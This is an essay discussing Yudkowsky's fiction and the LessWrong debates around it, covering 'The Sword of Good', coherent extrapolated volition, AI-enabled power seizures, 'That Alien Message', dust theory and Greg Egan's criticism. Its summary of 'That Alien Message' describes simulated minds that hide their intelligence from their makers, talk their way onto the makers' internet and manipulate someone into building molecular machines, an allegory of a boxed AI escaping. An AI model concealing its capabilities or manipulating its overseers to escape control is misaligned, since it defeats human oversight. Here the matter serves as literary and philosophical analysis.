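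Some readers recognized themselves in this. One was appalled to have thought "they're just worms" and then accepted the characters' disgust anyway. Others had predicted the ending, and dclayh guessed it when the party killed the magus without explaining what he had done to deserve it. Another objected that readers who seem to accept a story's norms may accept only that the characters live by them. This objection fairly limits what the trick can prove, since a reader can accept Selena killing orcs in the story without agreeing to kill anyone.

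A commenter called dfranke hadn't found the orc scene suspicious, because a species could exist that really was hostile to humanity by nature. Yudkowsky accepted the premise but faulted Hirou for seeing ugly creatures that the people around him expected him to kill, and not checking whether they were hostile. Even if Dolf's labels had been accurate, Hirou would still have acted without evidence.

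Other fantasy writers had already reversed these roles. Commenters mentioned Jacqueline Carey's *The Sundering*, which Yudkowsky called more powerful than his own story, though he thought its message was different: that both sides have their reasons. Vhazhar rejects any such view, answering "Absolutely not" when Hirou expects a speech about good and evil being two sides of the same coin. Another commenter, cousin_it, brought up Nick Perumov's sequel to *The Lord of the Rings*, in which a rebel leader unites peoples with real grievances. The magic rings he uses to gain strength turn him into a monster, and when he realizes this he lets the hero kill him. Perumov's ending raises the possibility that Vhazhar is right about the Empire but still a bad person to put in charge of everything, a problem that reversing the labels does not solve.

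### Good intentions and good judgement

The second argument is that good intentions do not supply wisdom. Dolf warns Hirou early on that the Sword may strengthen his hand but won't guide his steps, and Hirou repeats this at the end. The best evidence is Hirou himself, who carried the Sword safely while he helped to kill the orcs, the magus and the courier. Since a person can pass the Sword's test and still do great wrong, Vhazhar's survival shows that he means well, but not that he will use his power wisely.

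The case against Dolf also rests on better evidence than the case for Vhazhar. Hirou saw the orcs, the beggar and the courier for himself, but he relies on Vhazhar's word and the Sword's verdict for the history of the war and Vhazhar's plans. Hanson found Hirou's conversion too quick to be believable, and TuviaDulin thought Hirou showed he had learned nothing by killing Dolf without trying to verify anything. Another commenter defended the speed as realistic because people can deny mounting evidence until they suddenly accept it, but this explains Hirou's decision without justifying it.

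Hirou also decides while other people's pain fills his mind. One listener commented on the page for the Methods of Rationality Podcast's audio version that the lines leading up to "make it stop" had made them cry. The suffering gives Hirou a reason to want a different world, but it isn't evidence that Vhazhar's will be better.

### Is the spell a Friendly AI?

One commenter asked whether trusting the Lord of Dark was like trusting that any Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, would improve things. The commenter also asked what assurance Hirou had that the Lord of Dark was "Friendly". On this reading, casting the spell stands for switching on a superintelligent AI. Tyrrell_McAllister took up the idea and was surprised that Yudkowsky, of all people, would let a character solve Friendliness with thirty seconds of slightly above-average moral intuition.

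Yudkowsky only partly agreed with this reading. He said that his warnings about losing nearly everything of value without a rigorous theory applied to AIs, and that human minds copied into computers would be "a whole different story", with a sizeable chance of success. But if Vhazhar meant to run the world directly, without moral magic like the Sword's, he faced "a full-fledged Friendly AI problem". When Vladimir_Nesov suggested that the legend might exaggerate Vhazhar's personal rule, Yudkowsky replied that the legend was right about that, and that he had not guaranteed a happy ending.

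Yudkowsky's optimism about human minds also had limits. Psy-Kosh asked what someone should do after working out how to copy a mind into a computer. Yudkowsky strongly advised against altering oneself, because upgrading a human mind is a race between how smart it gets and how insane it gets.

### Extrapolating everyone

Five years earlier, Yudkowsky had proposed a very different way to direct such power. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky calls this his volition. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing so because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An AI that took this hope into account would not count the murder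 as part of his volition.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same method to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together". It would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky names three things that make a prediction less usable:

- Spread is the range of different wishes that a person might plausibly end up with.
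- Muddle is the extent to which a person's wishes contradict each other.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

This scheme weighs preferences by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one, and if the predictions became too chaotic, it would stop instead of guessing. Within two days, Yudkowsky had doubts about building these rules in from the start, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace a poor first design.

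The story's ending conflicts with this proposal's central principle. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers of such an AI deserve no larger vote than anyone else. When a questioner suggested following a rare person or group with a better vision, Yudkowsky objected, "What if our best are not good enough?" He also remarked that anyone can refrain from taking over the world when it seems like a bad idea, but that refraining takes courage when it seems like a good one. Vhazhar takes over because it seems like a good idea, and Hirou lets him because Vhazhar seems to be the best candidate.

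The essay's reason for this restraint would also apply to Hirou and Vhazhar. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence, don't know that they are evil, and sincerely fear making a mistake. He would advise them to consult everyone's extrapolated wishes, and he concludes that he should follow the same advice because he can't rule out equally deep errors of his own. If Vhazhar has a serious moral blind spot, nothing in the story would correct it except his own caution.

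The essay's nearest equivalent to the Sword is a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who might review the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The Sword also gives a yes or no, but it examines the person, not the outcome. The essay had already explained why examining the person is not enough: "honest goodness does not guarantee a good outcome". The programmer in "Failed Utopia #4-2" at least tried to foresee bad outcomes with his 107 precautions.

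Coherent extrapolated volition has serious problems too. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that it would be very hard to build and that human values might not converge. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80% of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to prevent this by building in a list of rights, which he thought would amount to the programmers taking over the world. He would, however, let them keep an off switch until the final launch. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, judged the proposal clearer than the Singularity Institute's earlier guidelines but complained that it discounted politics before the Singularity. This objection is weighty because somebody still has to build the AI and choose how it extrapolates, and Yudkowsky admitted that those choices would make huge differences.

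### Who else on the next try?

Tyrrell_McAllister also asked why Hirou trusts the Sword. The name "Sword of Good" could be as misleading as "Lord of Dark", so the story's argument about labels counts against its ending. RobinZ suggested that Vhazhar could have studied the records of earlier wielders to see whether the Sword's values matched his own. Furcas replied that those wielders might have deceived themselves about what they valued.

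Yudkowsky answered that the Sword had not killed Vhazhar, and that Vhazhar must be an excellent moral philosopher to have seen through the values of his own society. He also asked, "And if not him, then who else on the next try?" Yudkowsky thought somebody would eventually attempt the spell again, since it is possible.

This is a strong reply if refusing Vhazhar only leaves the power to someone worse, but commenters saw other possibilities. PlatypusNinja proposed that Hirou keep the Sword and ask the wizards to spend a day a week healing people. swestrup noted that kingdoms in our world have sometimes given way to better governments without a magical ruler. cousin_it's answer depended on whether Vhazhar could remove the worst evils and then step down. If he had to rule forever, cousin_it would kill him, smash the device and try to stop every later Lord of Dark. Someone replied that the prophecy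 might have begun this way, with an earlier hero who decided the spell was not worth the risk.

The disagreement depends on how soon the next attempt would come and whether anyone could prevent it, and the story doesn't settle either point. Delay also harms people. MarkusRamikin argued that a person who could remake the world and refuses is to blame for every evil that follows. Chaosmosis replied that a person who acts and ruins everything is to blame for that.

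### Power and legitimacy

Researchers and companies now treat a seizure of power by one person or a small group as a practical danger of AI. Forethought, a research organisation, argued in its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such seizures have usually required. Vhazhar's position in "The Sword of Good" can be read as similar, because he needs only one man's help to gain ultimate power, though Forethought does not make this comparison.

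In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. They count among the most catastrophic outcomes a global takeover by people, explicitly including Anthropic and its employees, who use AI to seize power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article, highlights a related passage in which Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

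By this standard, Hirou should not have followed Dolf's orders. He also should not have helped Vhazhar, because nobody else had any say in the spell. A rule about legitimacy depends on how someone gains power, so it could stop a sincere but mistaken ruler who would pass the Sword's test. The rule is harder to apply in Hirou's world, where the Empire's rulers inherit their power and are planning an invasion. Refusing Vhazhar would leave them in charge. Yudkowsky similarly told readers who would have stopped the spell that the characters "don't have the same options we do".

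Somebody also has to decide which uses of power are legitimate. A critic writing for Lawfare asked who has the power to confer constitutional authority, and why Anthropic wanted that legitimacy for its product. Anthropic chose the word "constitution", and the word alone gives the document no public authority.

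## "The Finale of the Ultimate Meta Mega Crossover" and two other stories about the nature of reality

"The Finale of the Ultimate Meta Mega Crossover," "The Hero With A Thousand Chances" and "That Alien Message" are all about people trying to work out what kind of reality they live in. In "The Hero With A Thousand Chances," Hirou has most of the evidence he needs but draws no conclusions from it. The civilization in "That Alien Message," which Yudkowsky published in 2008, infers a great deal from very little evidence.

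### A civilization reads the stars

"That Alien Message" is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars scattered across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star every 1,005 milliseconds. Something has timed the light to reach Earth in sequence. If each change counts as one binary digit, the sequence forms a string of bits.

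The string is highly redundant. The first two groups of 32 bits differ in only 7 places, and after 16,384 bits, or 512 groups, the message roughly starts again. This suggests a grid with 512 cells per row. The stars stop after 256 rows and about seven weeks, having delivered 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

Two theories survive years of study. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, whose cells change by a fixed rule. To avoid theories tailored to the data, researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and test their models on the other 224. A second grid arrives ten years later. Within 128 bits it fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects, and it looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid forces a major revision, but from the fifth onwards the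 grids look almost exactly as the physicists expect.

Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence reasoning by the rules of probability and watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But a hypothesis that starts at one in a million needs only about 20 perfectly informative bits to reach even odds. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones. A theory whose shortest program is k bits long starts with a weight of roughly 2⁻ᵏ, so about k informative bits could be enough to pick it out. If the basic laws of physics fitted into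 10,000 bits (an invented figure), a few webcam frames would contain far more data than that, though much of it would be redundant.

The obvious objection is that sparse data fit many theories. A bit of data helps to choose between two theories only if they predict different things, and Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple falling on Earth differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is too little for a webcam to register. The objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who claims only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, but considering a theory is far from knowing it is true. His physicists have the same problem, because their equations fit the second grid well but don't form a complete set of laws.

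The humans find the aliens' psychology harder to infer. Millennia later, they realize that tentacled creatures in the grids are trying to teach them the word for "rock". They conclude that their universe is a simulation on a computer belonging to rather stupid aliens, and they decide to hide how clever they are. Another million years pass before the aliens explain how to signal back. By then most people are in cryonic suspension, and a crew of nine supergeniuses runs the planet. The humans talk their way onto the aliens' internet and persuade someone to mix some vials that arrive by post, which gives the humans molecular machines in the outside world. This takes three alien days and half a billion human years. The humans are in the position of an AI whose makers, the aliens, think they have it safely boxed in. Arthur Frost later adapted the story for a video, and Yudkowsky reviewed the script.

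One reader in 2008 doubted that such an AI could deduce how to manipulate its makers. A species that breathes oxygen and has three kinds of colour receptor could have any of a wide range of psychologies, unless evolution keeps producing much the same minds. But the humans in the story spend the equivalent of half an hour of alien time in conversation and can test their guesses as they go, so they don't have to deduce alien psychology from a few frames. Their advantage is mostly speed. If an alien day is about as long as ours, they live some 60 billion times faster than the aliens. The story makes a good case for the value of time to think, but a much weaker one that anybody could learn a lot from three pictures of an apple.

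Yudkowsky also noticed an ethical problem with his ideal reasoner. Taken literally, Solomonoff induction would run every computable universe to check it, and so would create infinitely many sentient beings trapped inside the calculation.

### Zones, dust and a tower of simulations

The "Finale" is about people in a similar position. Yudkowsky posted it on fanfiction.net in September 2009 and introduced it on LessWrong with an apology for how philosophical it had become. It combines two science fiction novels, Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994).

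Vinge divides the galaxy into zones in which different levels of intelligence are possible. Near the core, in the Unthinking Depths, even human thought fails. Earth is in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and no machine becomes smarter than people. Further out, in the Beyond, ships can travel faster than light and automation improves. The Transcend, the outermost zone, is home to the Powers, superintelligences that humans can't understand. The scheme let Vinge put recognizable people in the same galaxy as minds that would otherwise have made them irrelevant. A law of nature that caps intelligence by location also looks like a rule somebody imposed, so his galaxy suits a story about simulations.

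*Permutation City* supplies the metaphysics. Its characters include Copies, which are computer simulations of people's brains and bodies. Paul Durham experiments on a Copy of himself. The Copy counts to ten while the computer works through his mental states out of order, and later on machines scattered around the world, and he notices nothing unusual. Durham reasons that if neither the order nor the location of the states matters, the pattern must hold the experience together by itself, without the computer's help. The states could then be unrelated events strewn across the universe like dust, and every consistent pattern of experience would exist whether or not anyone ran it. Durham acts on this dust theory by computing the first moments of an artificial universe and then switching off the program, and the universe's inhabitants carry on living.

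The last step is the weak one. In Durham's experiment, computers actually calculated each state, however strange the schedule. Finding a mind in random dust would require a key that matched each speck to a mental state, and the key would have to contain practically the whole mind. A defender can reply that the pattern can exist without anyone reading it. Egan himself has given a different reason for doubt, that our universe is much more orderly than it needs to be to contain observers. If every pattern were equally real, most people ought to find themselves somewhere less orderly.

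The novel also has an unsettling view of posthuman life. A Copy called Peer, who has unlimited time, deals with boredom by editing himself to be passionate about one arbitrary pursuit after another. At one point he has carved more than 160,000 table legs. Yudkowsky had quoted the passage in "Complex Novelty", one of his Fun Theory essays, which argued for a future that offers new things worth learning over one that removes the need for them.

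In the "Finale", Vinge's heroine Ravna is very sure that a series of escapes from one simulation into the next must end after finitely many steps. A LessWrong reader pointed out that programmers know how to build an environment where the escapes never end. Every program in it runs on an interpreter, a second program that carries out its instructions. Anyone who breaks out of a program reaches its interpreter, finds that the interpreter runs on another one, and can keep breaking out forever. The underlying machine doesn't need infinite memory at the start, because it creates each level only when somebody enters it.

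There is still a real machine, so Ravna may be right that reality has a base, but she couldn't tell when she had reached it. Even someone who escaped the whole tower could not rule out that the new level had come into existence a moment earlier to receive them. A hundred escapes would be no evidence that the next level was the last. If dust theory is true, searching for the bottom may not make sense, since no particular computer has to be there.

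### Winning the lottery by copying yourself

Dust theory also makes it hard to say what anyone should expect to happen next, because every continuation of their experience exists somewhere. In "The Anthropic Trilemma", an essay from the same month as the "Finale", Yudkowsky described a smaller version of the problem that assumes only that minds can run on computers.

Suppose such a person buys a lottery ticket with one chance in a billion of winning and has the computer pause them before the draw. If the ticket loses, the computer wakes them. If it wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of them, lets the copies enjoy the news for ten seconds, then pauses them and merges them back into one. If each copy is an equally likely future experience, the weight of winning is 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000, against almost 1 for losing, so the person should be about 99.9% sure of waking up as a winner. Yet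 the copying happens after the draw and has no effect on it.

Miller and Turchin summarize the ways out that Yudkowsky considered:

- Accept that copying gives people "anthropic psychic powers" over what they will experience.
- Expect to be a winner in 5 seconds and a loser in 15. This breaks an ordinary rule of probability, because everyone who sees the winning screen will still have won after the merger.
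- Deny that there is any meaningful sense in which a person can expect to wake up tomorrow as themselves and not as Britney Spears.
- Deny that two copies of the same computation carry more weight than one.

The last option stops the trick most neatly, but it has a drawback in a very large universe. If the number of copies makes no difference, an experience that occurs once by freak accident counts as much as one that occurs everywhere, and people no longer have a reason to expect tomorrow to be orderly. This is another form of Egan's worry about dust theory. The essay left the problem unsolved.

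Miller and Turchin think the choice is between two evils, some version of the psychic powers or an inconsistency in how we treat probability and identity. In their puzzle, a sleeper guesses the tenth digit of π and will survive the night only if the guess is right or seven coins all land heads. A survivor should be about 93% confident that the guess was right, because a one-in-ten guess is much likelier to succeed than a 1-in-128 run of heads. But a sleeper who believes in quantum immortality, the idea that people always find themselves in some branch of reality where they live, is certain of surviving. That sleeper should apparently be 93% confident in a blind guess about arithmetic before even going to sleep. Anyone who doubts quantum immortality can easily avoid this conclusion by accepting that the sleeper has an 89% chance of dying.

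### Luck that only survivors see

*The Hero With A Thousand Chances*, which Yudkowsky had published by late August 2009, applies this kind of reasoning to history. A council summons a hero to fight the Dust, an enemy that grinds everything into chaos and is unrelated to the Dust of Egan's theory. The Dust returns in a new form after each defeat, and the council's world has always survived through absurd strokes of luck, one of which is recognizably the end of *The Lord of the Rings*. The council attributes this luck to a hidden Counter-Force, but the hero realizes that no such force exists. Many worlds have faced the Dust and most have lost, so only people in the lucky ones are left to look for an explanation. If a world has one chance in ten of surviving each attack, one in 10²⁰ will survive twenty, and its chance of surviving the next will still be one in ten. The selection effect also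 explains why the Counter-Force has never saved a dying child, since a world can survive no matter how many children die.

The hero may be too sure of this. Many more worlds would survive with a real protector than by chance, so survival is some evidence for one, at least for people who think their own existence can count as evidence. One reader suggested that the council lives in an unlucky world, because most worlds beat the Dust for good and stopped needing heroes. Another compared the summoning ritual to habits such as turning in circles, which laboratory rats came to rely on when they always got a treat 30 seconds after entering a cage, whatever they did. Someone objected that what people do still affects how many worlds survive. The hero agrees with that in practice, and immediately asks for the historical records to look for a way to destroy the Dust permanently.

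### Should the founder write fan fiction?

The "Finale" prompted an argument about fundraising as well as one about metaphysics. Gwern, a writer and past donor to the Singularity Institute, imagined how a potential donor would react. The donor would reason that Friendly AI is supposed to be an extremely hard problem that demands extreme effort, but Yudkowsky had plainly spent a great many hours on anime and novels, so he could not be working very hard on it and there was no reason to give him money. Gwern put the series *Neon Genesis Evangelion* and its films at 16 hours and *Oh My Goddess* at more than 42, and guessed that the works Yudkowsky mentioned were a small fraction of those he had read or watched.

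Other readers were unconvinced by the arithmetic. One said they had probably eaten 100 kilograms of cheese over ten years without making a career of it. Others said that Yudkowsky might have an unusually good memory, or might have read about the shows without watching them.

Gwern then made a better argument, that the story would damage the Institute's serious image regardless of how Yudkowsky spent his time. Outsiders think badly of fan fiction, and when Gwern asked a chat channel what they associated with the word, the first answer was about creepy sex. One reader replied that Yudkowsky was the organization's mad scientist and that its president, Michael Vassar, was the one who needed to look respectable. Another said that someone who hopes to increase the amount of fun in the world should show some sign of having fun. A third was considering a donation because Yudkowsky ignored status,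 and joked that the Sword of Good should spare the contrarian and kill the courtier.

The discussion could not settle the matter because nobody in it had donation figures. Later events count somewhat against Gwern's fear. Yudkowsky went on to write *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which, according to his fiction page, has more than 5 million hits and more reviews than any other Harry Potter fan fiction. Those figures are evidence of a large audience, but they don't show how the fan fiction affected the Institute's standing with cautious donors. Gwern doesn't seem to have resented the "Finale", since Gwern's own *‘Sci-Fi’ directory* lists it along with "That Alien Message".

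### Egan's reply

Egan did not return Yudkowsky's admiration. His novel *Zendegi* (2010) contains an unflattering portrait of a blogger and a "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project", which *Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”* identifies as references to Overcoming Bias and the Singularity Institute. He returned to the subject in his 2024 story "Death and the Gorgon", where Optimized Giving, a charity concerned with humanity's long-term future, is a front for contract killings. When someone on Twitter found it funny that LessWrong readers liked his books, Egan answered that some of them still liked the early ones that "predate the cult".

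In comments posted under his name, Egan also accused Yudkowsky and Bostrom of contriving probabilities for immensely unlikely disasters and adjusting them until their own projects looked like the best use of anybody's money. The mathematician John Baez agreed that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous benefit is an unstable way to make decisions. This criticism is strong against someone who argues from tiny probabilities, but many people who worry about AI think the probability is substantial. Egan's reason for thinking it tiny was less clear. He wrote that all of Yudkowsky's arguments about the dangers and benefits of AI were appeals to intuition, as were the opposing arguments.

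Egan's fiction suggests one intuition behind his view. *Schild's Ladder* (2002) mentions in passing a proof that no kind of general intelligence is superior to the human kind except in speed and memory. LessWrong readers answered that speed would be enough. Machines limited to human-style thought could still run millions of times faster, copy themselves and coordinate better than people. Egan had imagined something similar in *Diaspora* (1997), where software citizens live 800 times faster than biological humans and could have destroyed them if they had been less peaceful. "That Alien Message" makes the same point at greater length. The beings who outwit their makers in that story are flesh-and-blood humans, only cleverer on average and with far more time.

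*Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”* is by a member of the community Egan mocks, one who likes his later work and thinks much of the satire is deserved. It mainly objects that the 2024 story dismisses ideas such as Bostrom's simulation argument as old science fiction clichés without giving a reason to think them false. It also concedes that satire may be the wrong place for counterarguments, which take many words and don't advance the plot.
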